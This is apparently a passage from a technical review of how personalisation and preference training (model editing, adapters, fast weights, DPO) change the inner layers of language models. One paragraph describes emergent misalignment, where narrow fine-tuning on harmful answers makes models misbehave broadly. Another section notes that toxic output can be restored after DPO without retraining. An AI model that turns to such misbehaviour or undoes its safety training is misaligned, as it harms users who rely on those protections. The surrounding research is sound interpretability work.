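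To make edits less dependent on wording, Huang and colleagues give each subject and each target a cluster of near-synonyms, such as "pastime" and "interest" for "hobby", or "biking" for "cycling". They tested this on UPQA, a new dataset they built from over 1,000 attributes of synthetic personas. UPQA tests each preference with a direct question, a paraphrased question, an implicit question ("What should I do this weekend?") and a request for a product.

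ROME did well on the direct questions but failed to generalise to the other three kinds, much as its edits to facts often did not carry over to synonyms. FT-M, a form of fine-tuning whose loss covers only the target answer, generalised better. Larger clusters helped on paraphrased and implicit questions, but going beyond three synonyms added little. The editors benefit from being given the synonyms, which suggests that a single edit mostly links particular phrases and falls short of giving the model a fact it can reason with.

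The edits lasted through up to ten turns of unrelated conversation before the test question. Edited models kept taking the preference into account, while models that were only given it at the start did so less than 20% of the time by the eighth turn. But the criterion was lenient. Claude Sonnet 4 judged the answers and passed any that showed awareness of the preference, so one that mentioned the allergy but still recommended a restaurant famous for its peanut sauce could have passed.

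Side effects on general benchmarks were small. ROME lowered the score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 62.0% to 61.5% in Llama 3 8B and from 58.4% to 57.3% in OLMo 2 7B. These scores are averages over five edits, and they do not measure whether the peanut rule appears in answers meant for someone else.

Huang and colleagues did not run a control that edited only attention. ROME and one of their fine-tuning baselines change a feed-forward layer. Huang and colleagues say the usual practice is to find the relevant layer with causal tracing before editing. Their results are evidence that editing can make a model recall a preference, but give no reason to think that editing attention would work less well.

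### Adapters for a user's history

Zhang, Kim and Liu (2024), in *Personalized LLM Response Generation with Parameterized User Memory Injection*, come closest to making the whole argument. They cite Geva and colleagues for the view that feed-forward layers are a memory bank, compare this with memory in the brain, and conclude that a user's history should go there. Their method, MiLP, works as follows:

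1. Collect the user's profile, posts or past dialogues.
2. Choose a configuration, which consists of the feed-forward layers that get LoRA adapters, the number of adapters (up to 32) and their rank (from 8 to 96).
3. Train the adapters on the user's history and measure how well the model predicts and reproduces the user's real responses.
4. Use these results to choose a more promising configuration, and repeat until the search converges.
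5. Fine-tune the resulting model on examples of instructions and responses.

The search uses Bayesian optimisation. A statistical model predicts the performance of untried configurations and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. A second function balances trying promising configurations against exploring unfamiliar ones.

Zhang and colleagues tested MiLP on product questions from Amazon, conversations from Reddit and medical dialogues. They compared it with methods that put the user's history in the prompt, retrieved relevant pieces of it, or compressed it into a learned vector. MiLP had a higher ROUGE-L score than the best of these on all three datasets. ROUGE-L measures how closely an answer's wording follows a reference answer. The lead was 0.8 to 2.1 points with Llama 2 7B and 0.03 to 0.5 points with Llama 2 13B. MiLP also had a tuning advantage, because Zhang and colleagues searched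 for its configuration on these tasks but took the other methods' configurations from the original papers.

Their most relevant experiment restricted what the search could vary. The scores below are for Llama 2 13B and measure how many words an answer shares with the user's own earlier content:

| What the search could vary | Amazon | Reddit | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of adapters | 2.011 | 0.604 | 2.027 |
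| Rank | 2.017 | 0.601 | 2.034 |
| Layers | 1.921 | 0.597 | 2.001 |
| Number and rank | 2.016 | 0.604 | 2.073 |
| Number and layers | 2.130 | 0.731 | 2.196 |
| Rank and layers | 2.195 | 0.767 | 2.197 |
| All three | 2.283 | 0.864 | 2.337 |

Choosing the layers was the least useful option by itself, but it improved the results once the search could also adjust the number or rank of the adapters. So depth seems to matter among the feed-forward layers. A model can also score well here by repeating the user's words, even if the user wouldn't want that.

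Zhang and colleagues report that MiLP's relative gain is larger in models with more layers. They attribute this to deeper layers learning more semantic features, again citing the 2020 paper. However, their figures do not show a consistent trend. On the medical dialogues, the gain in ROUGE-L over the best alternative was 0.4% for the small model DialoGPT and 1.2% for Llama 2 13B, but on Reddit it was 4.5% for DialoGPT and 0.1% for Llama 2 13B.

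None of MiLP's main comparisons puts the same adapters into attention layers. MiLP therefore passes a version of the first test, for a mixture of personal facts, opinions and habits of speech. The experiments don't settle the second test, and scores for similarity to a user's writing provide little evidence about the third.

### Comparisons in fast weights

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, propose P-TTT, a method that uses a user's past comparisons of answers to personalise a reward model. A reward model scores answers, so P-TTT does not by itself change how a language model writes. The usual way to personalise a reward model is to put these comparisons in the prompt, but Wang and colleagues found that this works badly. When they swapped the labels "chosen" and "rejected" in the prompt, so that the user appeared to want the opposite, only 14% of the model's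 correct predictions changed on average.

In P-TTT, the comparisons change a few matrices instead. These are fast weights, meaning weights that the model updates while it is in use. They are the feed-forward down-projections in every sixth layer. For each comparison, the model reads both answers, and at the last token of each one, P-TTT takes the vector of hidden-unit activations in the feed-forward layer, $k^+$ for the chosen answer and $k^-$ for the rejected one. It then changes the down-projection $W$ by

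$$\Delta W = \eta\, v\,(k^+ - k^-)^\top,$$

where $\eta$ is a step size and $v$ is a direction that the method derives from the reward model's final layer, the one that turns a vector into a score. No backpropagation is necessary at this stage, since the formula gives the update directly. To score a new answer, the model uses the changed matrix at the answer's last token only.

Let $r$ be the weight vector of the final scoring layer. In the simplified case of a single block that Wang and colleagues analyse, the score of a new answer with activations $k$ then changes by

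$$r^\top \Delta W\, k = \eta\,(r \cdot v)\,\big((k^+ - k^-)\cdot k\big).$$

For example, let $\eta = 0.5$ and $r \cdot v = 1$, and let the chosen and rejected answers have activations (2, 1) and (1, 2). The difference is (1, −1). A new answer with activations (3, 1) gains 0.5 × (3 − 1) = 1 point, and one with (1, 3) loses 1 point. Swapping the labels reverses both changes, so the prediction depends on which answer was preferred.

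The update has the same form as an entry in a key-value memory, which makes it tempting to see P-TTT as storing preferences as facts. But the value is the same for every comparison. After $m$ comparisons, the total change is

$$W_u - W_0 = \eta\, v \left(\sum_{i=1}^{m} (k_i^+ - k_i^-)\right)^\top,$$

where $W_0$ is the original matrix and $W_u$ the user's version. This is still a single column times a single row. A memory of facts can return Paris for one key and Rome for another, whereas this one returns more or less of $v$ for any input. Two comparisons with opposite difference vectors cancel out. What the matrix holds about a user is closer to a running total of likes and dislikes than to a list of statements about them.

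On pairs of answers from simulated users, Qwen2.5-0.5B predicted the preferred answer in the following percentages of cases. UF-P-2 and UF-P-4 contain users who care about different aspects of quality, and PersonalLLM creates users by combining existing reward models:

| Method | UF-P-2 | UF-P-4 | PersonalLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| No personalisation | 49.9 | 58.4 | 48.8 |
| Comparisons in the prompt | 53.3 | 60.5 | 51.1 |
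| P-TTT with a next-token objective | 50.1 | 58.2 | 50.0 |
| P-TTT with updates at every token | 59.5 | 50.2 | 53.7 |
| P-TTT | 75.4 | 64.0 | 61.3 |

With P-TTT, swapping the labels changed 78% of the correct predictions. Results for Llama 3.2 1B were similar. The most informative comparison is with the next-token version, which updates the same feed-forward matrices but uses values designed to predict the next token. Its accuracy is about the same as with no personalisation, so updating these weights is not enough to make P-TTT work without the right training signal.

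Wang and colleagues take their choice of weights from *In-Place Test-Time Training* (Feng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) and do not cite the 2020 paper for it. Feng and colleagues wanted models to store information from long texts by updating weights while processing them. They chose the down-projection mainly for practical reasons. Replacing attention in a pretrained model is risky, and a new layer with random weights would require a lot of compute for retraining, whereas the down-projection is already in the model. They also call feed-forward layers a form of key-value memory and find it natural to store temporary information there too, but they state that any parameters can serve as fast weights.

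Wang and colleagues report no attention-only control among their main experiments, though one would be easy to define because the formula works for any matrix that receives a vector of activations, including an attention output matrix. P-TTT also trains more than the feed-forward layers. Before any user's comparisons arrive, Wang and colleagues fine-tune all the weights of the reward model so that it can use the updates. The updates for each user then change only feed-forward matrices.

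### A professor's style

*PERSA* (Ranjan, Grover and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to comment on students' code in the style of a particular professor. It uses reinforcement learning from human feedback, starting with supervised fine-tuning on the professor's own comments. Both stages train only LoRA adapters in the model's top four blocks.

Ranjan and colleagues write in the abstract that they update only the top blocks "and their feed-forward projections", but in the method section they add attention projections. They put adapters on the query, key, value and attention output matrices as well as the three feed-forward ones. If all the adapters had the same rank, about a third of the adapter parameters in a Llama-3.1-8B block would be in attention. PERSA therefore tests training the top blocks, and is not evidence for training only the feed-forward layers.

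As a way to imitate the professor, it seems to work. In a blind comparison, 12 instructors preferred its comments to those of the unadapted model in 83.6% of cases and the unadapted model's in 1.8%. A classifier that estimates how much a comment sounds like the professor gave these average scores for Llama 3.2 3B:

| Training | Style score |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 82.0% |
| With reinforcement learning, all weights | 92.0% |
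| With reinforcement learning, adapters in all blocks | 96.0% |
| With reinforcement learning, adapters in the top two blocks | 94.0% |
| With reinforcement learning, adapters in the top four blocks | 96.2% |

Ranjan and colleagues take this as support for the idea that style is concentrated in late layers. But adapters in all blocks do practically as well as adapters in the top four. The test set has 40 comments, 20% of the 200 in the dataset, so a moderate change in one comment's score could account for a gap of 0.2 points. The unadapted Llama model also scores 34.8% in the main results and 14.0% in this experiment, a much larger discrepancy than the differences at issue. The researchers did not test adapters in only the bottom four blocks, only the attention layers, or only the feed-forward layers.

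The case for the design therefore rests largely on other people's work. Ranjan and colleagues cite a 2020 paper by Geva and colleagues for the claim that higher layers and feed-forward layers disproportionately encode tone, patterns of discourse and stylistic preferences. That paper tested none of this. Its annotators found semantic patterns in upper layers, but these concerned matters such as topic, not tone. The paper also didn't compare feed-forward layers with attention, so it gives no basis for saying "disproportionately".

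Ranjan and colleagues also claim that changes in style and alignment during training are concentrated in late layers, often in feed-forward ones. They cite the 2020 paper again and Liang and colleagues' *Can large language models provide useful feedback on research papers?*, which seems to be about a different subject. They cite Moradi and colleagues' *Exploring the landscape of large language models* for a similar claim about reinforcement learning from human feedback. Its title suggests a broad overview, so even if the paper contains the claim, the evidence would have to come from the experiments behind that claim.

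### Style neurons

*Style-Specific Neurons for Steering LLMs in Text Style Transfer* (Lai, Hangya and Fraser, 2024) is the most relevant of the papers PERSA cites, because it at least deals with style. Lai and colleagues used Llama 3 8B, without further training, to rewrite text in another style, for instance to make a polite sentence impolite. To find the units for each style, they ran texts in both styles through the model, kept the most active feed-forward units for each, and discarded those that appeared on both lists. Discarding the shared units mattered a lot, because with an earlier selection method nearly 95% of the units for "democratic" and "republican" texts were the same.

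They then set the units for the original style to zero. The percentages are the share of rewritten texts that a classifier assigned to the desired style, and higher perplexity means less fluent text:

| Rewriting | Desired style, before | Desired style, after | Perplexity, before | Perplexity, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informal to formal | 80.0% | 80.5% | 92.5 | 104.2 |
| Formal to informal | 11.2% | 13.6% | 87.7 | 96.8 |
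| Impolite to polite | 79.5% | 80.1% | 105.4 | 127.3 |
| Polite to impolite | 14.8% | 19.4% | 92.3 | 105.1 |

The gains are small, and fluency drops every time. Lai and colleagues had to add a special decoding method to restore it. Setting the units for the desired style to zero had a larger effect in one case, lowering the success rate for making impolite text polite from 79.5% to 65.5%. So some of these units contribute to style. But the comparison did not include zeroing an equal number of random units, so it is unclear how much of the drop is specific to style.

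Most of the style units were in the last few layers, especially the final one. This finding fits PERSA's design best, but it may partly reflect the selection method. Lai and colleagues ranked units by how active they were, so if activations are generally larger near the end of the model, more units from there will be selected.

Ranjan and colleagues also credit Lai and colleagues with showing that style is localised in feed-forward layers. Lai and colleagues looked for style units only in feed-forward layers, because these layers hold about two-thirds of the model's parameters and strongly affect its output. Their search would have missed an attention head that made the model polite, so it could not have shown that style is localised in the feed-forward layers.

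## What preference training changes inside a model

PERSA and MiLP limit training to certain weights, and their developers then measured the answers. If training may change any weight, researchers can compare the model before and after to see where the change took place. "Where" can mean three things:

- which weights changed
- which activations differ when both versions of the model read the same text
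- which components carry the effect, so that restoring their old output brings back the old answer.

A toy model shows that these can have different answers. Its attention layer writes a number into a scratch entry of the residual stream, and three feed-forward units follow. Unit A is active if the number is above 1, and adds three times the excess to the score for a short answer. Unit B copies the number into an entry that nothing reads. Unit C is inactive on this prompt. Training raises the attention layer's number from 1 to 2 and also changes unit C's value vector, so the score for a short answer rises from 0 to 3:

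| Component | Did its weights change? | Output before and after | Score if its old output is restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention layer | Yes | 1, 2 | 0 |
| Unit A | No | 0, 3 | 0 |
| Unit B | No | 1, 2 | 3 |
| Unit C | Yes | 0, 0 | 3 |

Unit A accounts for the whole effect, although none of its weights changed. The attention layer also accounts for the whole effect, because unit A depends on it, so the two shares add up to 200%. Unit B's activation changed, but the change doesn't matter. One of unit C's weights changed, but that change doesn't matter on this prompt.

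Like unit A, attention layers can carry part of the effect of feed-forward-only training even though their weights stay fixed.

### When one kind of layer changes and another carries the effect

Zuo, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Mechanistic Insights into LoRA*, put rank-8 adapters only on the query, key and value matrices of Qwen2.5-0.5B. They fine-tuned the model on four instruction datasets, which covered English and Chinese instructions, programming and dialogue. They then intervened on the output of one layer at a time and measured how far the probability of the adapted model's top token $t^*$ moved:

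$$S_c(x) = \left|\,p(t^* \mid x) - p_c(t^* \mid x)\,\right|.$$

Here $p_c$ is the probability after the intervention on layer $c$. Suppose the top token has a probability of 0.60, which falls to 0.32 after an intervention on a feed-forward layer and to 0.40 after one on an attention layer. The scores are 0.28 and 0.20, so the feed-forward layer's share is 58%. In the experiment, the feed-forward layers had 58.4% of the total and the attention layers had 41.6%, although training had changed no feed-forward weights. The feed-forward share was between 57.3% and 59.5% on every dataset.

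This does not mean that the feed-forward layers carry 58.4% of what the model learned. Intervening on a layer can also disrupt work that it already did before fine-tuning. In a separate experiment, Zuo and colleagues replaced each layer's output with its output from a run with the adapters switched off, which isolates the effect of fine-tuning better. They also give reference shares for the model without adapters:

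| Dataset | Feed-forward share with rank-8 adapters | Reference without adapters |
|---|---|---|
| English instructions | 62.4% | 58.1% |
| Programming | 63.8% | 60.0% |
| Dialogue | 62.5% | 56.2% |

The feed-forward layers thus have the majority share even before fine-tuning, which raises it by only 4 to 6 points. The importance of whole layers before training also predicted their importance afterwards, with rank correlations of 0.63 to 0.89 across five adapter configurations. So the headline figure mostly reflects how much this model depends on its feed-forward layers in general.

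Removing the adapters from one projection at a time measures more directly what the trained weights do. Within attention, the value adapters accounted for about 46% of the effect, and the query and key adapters for about 27% each. Fine-tuning therefore changed both the information the heads move between positions and which positions they attend to. The training data were supervised instruction examples rather than preference comparisons, so the effects of preference training might be distributed differently across the projections.

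The opposite arrangement occurs in work on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful answers makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions too. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner and colleagues (2025) produced this behaviour in open models with data such as bad medical advice. One of their designs trains only a rank-1 adapter on a feed-forward down-projection. If $h$ is the vector of hidden-unit activations, the adapted layer outputs

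$$(W + ba^\top)h = Wh + (a \cdot h)\,b.$$

The adapter can only add a varying amount of a single direction $b$ to the residual stream. With the dimensions of Llama-3.1-8B, it would have 4,096 + 14,336 = 18,432 trainable parameters. It cannot store a separate response for each of the many questions on which the model's answers change, so most of the variety in the new answers must come from weights that training did not change. Later attention heads also read $b$ from the residual stream, so restoring the old outputs of some of those heads might undo part of the bad behaviour, even though their weights never changed. That result would not be evidence that training had to change those heads.

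### DPO against toxic text

Researchers have looked most closely at models trained with DPO to avoid toxic text. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024) studies Llama 2 7B and GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million parameters and 98,304 feed-forward units.

They first looked for toxicity in the models before DPO. They trained a linear probe, a classifier that multiplies the final residual stream by one learned vector, on about 562,000 comments labeled for toxicity. It classified 94% of held-out comments correctly. They then searched the feed-forward layers for value vectors that point in nearly the same direction as the probe. Many of these vectors promote swear words or sexual terms, and one in layer 12 of GPT-2 promotes "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant".

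To test whether these directions matter, they subtracted a multiple of one vector from the last layer's residual stream while GPT-2 generated text. The prompts were 1,199 openings that tend to elicit extremely toxic text. An automatic scorer rated the results, with higher numbers for more toxic text:

| GPT-2 medium | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.453 | 21.7 |
| One toxic value vector subtracted | 0.305 | 23.3 |
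| Probe vector subtracted | 0.245 | 23.6 |
| After DPO | 0.208 | 23.3 |

Subtracting the direction of a single value vector removes about a third of the toxicity. But this also counteracts whatever other units and attention heads have written in that direction, so the unit that the vector belongs to may contribute much less than a third.

For DPO, Lee and colleagues generated 24,576 pairs of continuations of Wikipedia sentences. GPT-2 wrote the preferred continuation in each pair by always choosing its most probable next token. For the rejected one, they used the probe to steer generation towards toxic text. No person compared the continuations. The preferred text was already GPT-2's default output, so the model did not have to learn to write anything new.

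After DPO, every weight matrix and vector in both models, including those in the attention layers, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its earlier version. The toxic value vectors barely changed. The size of the weight changes therefore does not show which part of the model DPO acted on. However, a similarity of 0.99 allows an angle of about 8 degrees between the old and new weights, and small changes in many vectors can add up.

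#### How GPT-2 avoids its toxic units

In GPT-2, the toxic units became less active on the same prompts. If DPO shifts the residual stream $x$ by $\delta$, its dot product with a unit's key $k$ becomes

$$k \cdot (x + \delta) = k \cdot x + k \cdot \delta.$$

A unit can switch off without any change to its key $k$ if the shift $\delta$ in its input points away from $k$. Suppose $k \cdot x = 1.5$ and $k \cdot \delta = -2$, so that the sum is −0.5. GPT-2 uses GELU, a smooth version of ReLU, and the activation falls from about 1.40 to −0.15. Lee and colleagues found a consistent shift of this kind before layer 19, which contains one of the most toxic value vectors, and similar patterns at other layers.

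They traced the shift to small changes in the value vectors of earlier layers. Most of these vectors had moved in the opposite direction to $\delta$, but they still shifted the stream along $\delta$ because GELU gives inactive units small negative activations. For example, if a unit has activation −0.1 and its value vector moves by $-0.02\,\delta$, its contribution to the stream moves by $+0.002\,\delta$. A thousand such units produce a shift of $2\,\delta$.

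Gradient descent would produce this pattern without any special mechanism. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output, so that moving the output along $-g$ lowers the loss. The output contains the term $m_i v_i$, so the gradient for the value vector $v_i$ is $m_i g$. A step of size $\eta$ changes $v_i$ by $-\eta m_i g$ and changes the unit's contribution by

$$m_i(-\eta m_i g) = -\eta m_i^2 g.$$

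The square of the activation is never negative, so the value vector's contribution moves in the useful direction whether the activation is positive or negative. If the activation is negative, the value vector itself has to move in the opposite direction.

The same calculation applies to an attention output matrix. Lee and colleagues compared the shift with changes in feed-forward value vectors but did not measure how much of it came from attention. Their experiment shows how feed-forward layers can produce such a shift, but not whether attention could too.

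In the first version of their paper, Lee and colleagues asked whether training only the bias terms could reproduce the shift. A bias is a constant vector that a layer adds regardless of its input. If this worked, the model could avoid toxic text without a memory that stores a separate response for each kind of prompt. They left the question to future work.

#### Closing the gates in Llama 2

In Llama 2 7B, which has gated feed-forward layers, DPO reduced both factors of the activation, the gate and the up score, for the toxic units that Lee and colleagues examined. Halving both factors would leave a quarter of the original activation. The model did not show the same shift away from toxic units. Its toxicity fell from 0.359 to 0.138, again with almost no change in the value vectors.

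DPO thus had a similar effect on the two models but worked differently in each, so a mechanism found in GPT-2 may not apply to current gated models. Lee and colleagues could bring back toxic text without retraining, to about its original level in GPT-2 and part of the way in Llama 2, which shows that DPO had made such text less likely without removing either model's capacity to produce it.

### Thousands of small shifts

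A fall in the activation of toxic units doesn't establish that this fall causes most of the drop in toxicity. Yang and colleagues, who include Lee, tested this by copying average activations from the DPO-trained model into the original one. They used GPT-2 medium, Gemma-2-2B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, with the same kind of training pairs but a different toxicity scorer. In each model, they first patched the 256 units whose value vectors were closest to the toxicity probe:

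| Model | Toxicity before DPO | With 256 toxic units patched | After DPO | Share of DPO's effect from these units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.465 | 0.210 | 24% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.245 | 2.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.455 | 0.191 | 16% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.241 | 3% |

In Llama, for example, patching lowered toxicity by 0.008, compared with 0.255 for DPO. Under a stricter selection, only units with recognisably toxic words among their top ten tokens were kept, and these accounted for less than 2% of the effect in the three larger models.

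The toxic units leave most of the effect unexplained, but they contribute a lot for their number. In Llama, 256 units are about 0.06% of the total, so a 3% share of the effect is about 50 times what it would be if every unit contributed equally.

#### Four ways to lower toxicity

Yang and colleagues looked for the rest in all the feed-forward units. They measured each unit's contribution to toxicity as the part of $m_i v_i$ that points along the probe. A unit can lower this in four ways, depending on the direction of its value vector and the sign of its activation. In these invented examples, each value vector has a dot product of 1 or −1 with the probe:

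| Value vector | Activation before | Activation after | Contribution before | Contribution after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards toxicity | 2.00 | 1.90 | 2.00 | 1.90 |
| Towards toxicity | −0.10 | −0.15 | −0.10 | −0.15 |
| Away from toxicity | 2.00 | 2.10 | −2.00 | −2.10 |
| Away from toxicity | −0.10 | −0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

Only the first row corresponds to dampening toxic units. In Llama, each of the four groups made up about a quarter of the units whose contribution fell. In GPT-2, over half of these units belonged to the last group, and only 7% to the first.

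In every model, slightly more than half of the units moved away from toxicity, from 52% in Gemma to 58% in GPT-2. The others moved towards it, so most of the shifts cancelled out, and the drop in toxicity is the net effect. In Gemma, about 8,200 more units moved away from toxicity than towards it. If each of its 239,616 units had moved at random, the typical difference would be about 490. This comparison is rough because units do not move independently, but it shows how a small majority can add up to a clear effect.

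Patching all four groups at once lowered toxicity to 0.139 in GPT-2, 0.260 in Gemma, 0.138 in Mistral and 0.278 in Llama. The reduction was larger than DPO's in GPT-2 and Mistral, and about 94% of DPO's in Gemma and 85% in Llama. Perplexity hardly changed, although the models' continuations of Wikipedia sentences overlapped less with the originals.

#### What patching leaves open

Yang and colleagues chose the four groups because their units had moved in the useful direction, so it isn't surprising that patching them works. When they patched the units that had moved the other way, toxicity rose in all four models, from 0.545 to 0.853 in GPT-2. They do not report patching every feed-forward unit together, which would have come closer to showing how much of DPO's net effect passes through the feed-forward layers and how much through attention.

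The groups' consistent behaviour also follows partly from how they were defined. If a value vector stays nearly the same, its contribution can fall only if its activation falls when the vector points towards toxicity, or rises when it points away. Across all units, the correlation between the activation shift and the value vector's similarity to the probe was at most 0.004, which does not suggest that DPO selectively reduced the activation of toxic units.

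The effects of the groups don't simply add up either. In Llama, the four groups contributed about equally along the probe. But when Yang and colleagues patched them one after another, toxicity fell by 0.008, then by a further 0.023, 0.074 and 0.113. Either the groups' effects depend on one another, or the probe is a poor guide to each group's effect on the text. Replacing an activation with its average is also cruder than DPO's changes, because the patched unit no longer responds to the particular prompt.

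In a further experiment, Yang and colleagues chose which units to adjust using only the probe and the original model, not the units' changes during DPO. They changed the activations of 55% of the units by 1%, in whichever direction should lower toxicity. Toxicity then matched DPO's in Llama, at 0.241, and was lower than DPO's in the other three models. Many tiny shifts in feed-forward activations are thus enough to make a model much less toxic, but they reduced the overlap with Wikipedia text more than DPO did. In Llama, the overlap fell from 0.225 to 0.196, compared with 0.221 after DPO.

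That evidence concerns activations and does not show which weights produce the shifts. In Yang and colleagues' models, training could also change attention weights. A feed-forward unit's activation may differ because its own key changed, because an earlier feed-forward layer changed, or because an attention head now brings in different information. Patching the unit gives the same result in all three cases.

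The account also depends on representing toxicity as a single direction. In GPT-2, Yang and colleagues tried three directions that corresponded roughly to strong swear words, milder insults and sexual terms. About 75% of the value vectors pointed towards toxicity on at least one of these and away from it on another. For many units, therefore, which of the four groups they belong to depends on the direction used. A preference for helpful answers probably has more aspects than toxicity does, so sorting units by their role would be even harder.

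### How many weights change, and why so little

Cosine similarity measures how far a vector or matrix has moved overall. Another measure is the share of individual weights that changed at all. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* that DPO and several reinforcement learning methods changed only 5% to 30% of the weights. The changes were spread across the layers, and nearly every weight matrix had a similarly small share of changed weights.

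Such sparse updates can still slightly change the activation of every feed-forward unit. In the up-projection of Llama-3.1-8B, each hidden unit has one input weight for each of the 4,096 entries of the residual stream. If training changes 10% of the matrix's weights, spread evenly, about 410 of each unit's input weights change.

The count also depends on how precisely the computer stores each weight. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, neighbouring values near 0.02 are about 0.00012 apart, so adding 0.00001 to a stored weight of 0.02 leaves it unchanged after rounding. Some weights may count as unchanged only because their updates were too small to record.

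Lee and colleagues suggest that the changes are small because DPO penalises a model for moving away from the reference model. They contrast this with Jain and colleagues' finding that ordinary fine-tuning on synthetic tasks produced localised changes in late layers. Lee and colleagues did not test this explanation by training a model without the penalty. The penalty applies to the probabilities of answers, not directly to the weights, and a model could in principle keep similar probabilities with quite different weights. A low learning rate and a short training run would also keep the changes small.

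Mukherjee and colleagues instead propose that changes are sparse because the training text is close to what the model would already write. In their experiments, penalties for moving away from the reference model had little effect on sparsity. Their explanation fits the toxicity experiments well, since GPT-2 wrote the preferred text itself. If it is right, training a model to prefer an unfamiliar way of writing might require larger or more widespread changes.

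### Changing what is stored or when it is used

These results suggest that preference training mostly changes when a model uses what it has stored, and changes the stored content less. For a feed-forward unit, one can separate the two exactly. If its activation changes from $m$ to $m'$ and its value vector from $v$ to $v'$, its contribution changes by

$$m'v' - mv = (m' - m)\,v + m'(v' - v).$$

The first term is a change in use, in which the unit adds more or less of the same vector. The second is a change in content, in which the vector itself changes. After DPO, the toxic units in GPT-2 and Llama 2 had much lower activations and almost the same value vectors, so nearly all of their change was in use. The recovery of toxic text also supports this. Yang and colleagues also cite Qi and colleagues, who found that alignment mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer. This would fit if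 the model could still produce its other continuations but began them less often.

The GPT-2 result shows one of the hypothesis's several weaknesses. The toxic units in later layers became less active because value vectors in earlier layers had changed, and by the formula, those were changes in content. The same training can therefore look like a change in use at layer 19 and a change in content at layer 10.

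The content a model stores can change even when each individual vector changes only slightly. In Garcia and colleagues' construction, nearly all the hidden units help store each fact. A model that stores facts this way could learn a new one by slightly changing thousands of value vectors, each of which would keep a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its old version. Finding out whether the content has changed requires testing which facts the model can still recall and which it can newly recall.

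If toxic text can be brought back after DPO, then DPO did not erase it, but DPO may also have added something new. In Llama 2 the toxicity only partly returned, so even the evidence that the old content survived is incomplete. The method of restoring it may have been too weak, or DPO may have changed more than the gates.

Toxicity is also a favourable case for the hypothesis, because the models could already write harmless text and DPO only had to make them do so more consistently. A preference for brief answers may be similar, since most models can write briefly. But a model doesn't already store the fact that a particular user is vegetarian, so training would have to add it.

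If the hypothesis holds for ways of answering, it weakens the case for training the weights that store the relevant content. Training can make a model write fewer insults by changing when the corresponding units are active, without changing the model's knowledge of insults. Training only the feed-forward layers or only attention could change these activations.

The most direct test of the targeting idea would be to apply preference training to only the weights that elicit the undesirable text. Lee and colleagues mention this experiment but did not run it. Yang and colleagues' results suggest that it would reproduce little of what DPO normally does in the larger models, though training only a few units might find a different solution than DPO does when it can change all the weights.

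## Layers and attention heads in which preference effects are found

In the toxicity experiments, DPO worked through many small shifts in feed-forward units, and Mukherjee and colleagues found changed weights in nearly every matrix. But other researchers have traced preferences to particular layers or attention heads, though rarely to the same ones. They used "preference" to mean general helpfulness, the tastes of individual users, or a model's own choices between immediate and later rewards. Some looked for the layers where an effect appears in the activations, and others for the layers where training works best.

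### A single layer in the middle

Chaudhury (2025), in *Alignment is Localized*, compared Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers numbered 0 to 15, with its Instruct version. The test material was 80 pairs of answers from an Anthropic dataset in which people had marked the better answer. For each pair, Chaudhury measured the margin by which a model favours the better answer:

$$\log p(y_w \mid x) - \log p(y_l \mid x).$$

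Chaudhury then copied the Instruct model's hidden states into the base model, one layer at a time, and recorded how the margin changed. The gains were largest in the middle layers. Chaudhury also used a LASSO regression, which sets most predictors' coefficients to zero, to predict the gain from the distance between the two models' activations at each layer. Only layer 8 kept a non-zero coefficient, and Chaudhury concludes that alignment is concentrated in a bottleneck in the middle of the model.

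But the coefficient for layer 8 is negative (−0.18), so the predicted gain was smaller when the two models differed more at that layer. If layer 8 carried the preference, one would expect the opposite. The choice of layer 8 may also be partly arbitrary. Every layer adds to the same residual stream, so the distances at neighbouring layers are probably similar, and LASSO tends to keep one of several similar predictors and drop the others. With only 80 pairs, LASSO might have selected layer 7 or 9 if the sample had been slightly different.

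The patching result is also hard to interpret. A layer's "hidden states" are normally the residual stream after that layer. In that case, copying them at layer 8 combines the Instruct model's layers 0 to 8 with the base model's layers 9 to 15, so the result reflects nine layers together. Copying them at layer 15 leaves little of the base model except the final step to the vocabulary, and should give nearly the Instruct model's own margin. If the effect is larger in the middle than at the end, the hybrid must have a larger margin for the better answers than the Instruct model does, which would be odd if the middle layers were where the Instruct model's preferences are stored.

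Chaudhury also copied only the four main directions of the activations at layer 9, which reproduced the full effect (161.6, compared with 160.3). These directions contain about 15% of the variance in the activations according to the text, but 98.6% according to the table. A small part of the activations carries the preference if the lower figure is right, but with 98.6% of the variance, copying these directions is nearly the same as copying the full activations, and we learn nothing about preferences from the result.

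Chaudhury describes the Instruct model as the product of supervised fine-tuning but labels it as a DPO model in the results. Either way, the model has also learned to follow instructions and hold a conversation, so its differences from the base model don't necessarily come from preference training. Comparing a model just before and just after DPO would avoid this problem. The study covers only one pair of models, and it patches whole layers, so it doesn't test whether attention or feed-forward layers matter more.

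### Training one group of layers at a time

Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, asked which layers are best to train. They started from a version of Llama-3.1-8B that they had fine-tuned on conversations, and ran DPO on only the top or bottom one or three blocks, with all the other blocks frozen. The first two columns show how often a judge model preferred the answers to reference answers, and MT-Bench is a score out of 10:

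| Trained blocks | AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1% | 3.6% | 6.71 |
| Top one | 4.0% | 8.2% | 5.67 |
| Top three | 4.1% | 10.4% | 6.32 |
| Bottom one | 14.9% | 24.8% | 7.37 |
| Bottom three | 16.4% | 25.3% | 7.40 |
| All 32 | 20.2% | 26.2% | 7.47 |

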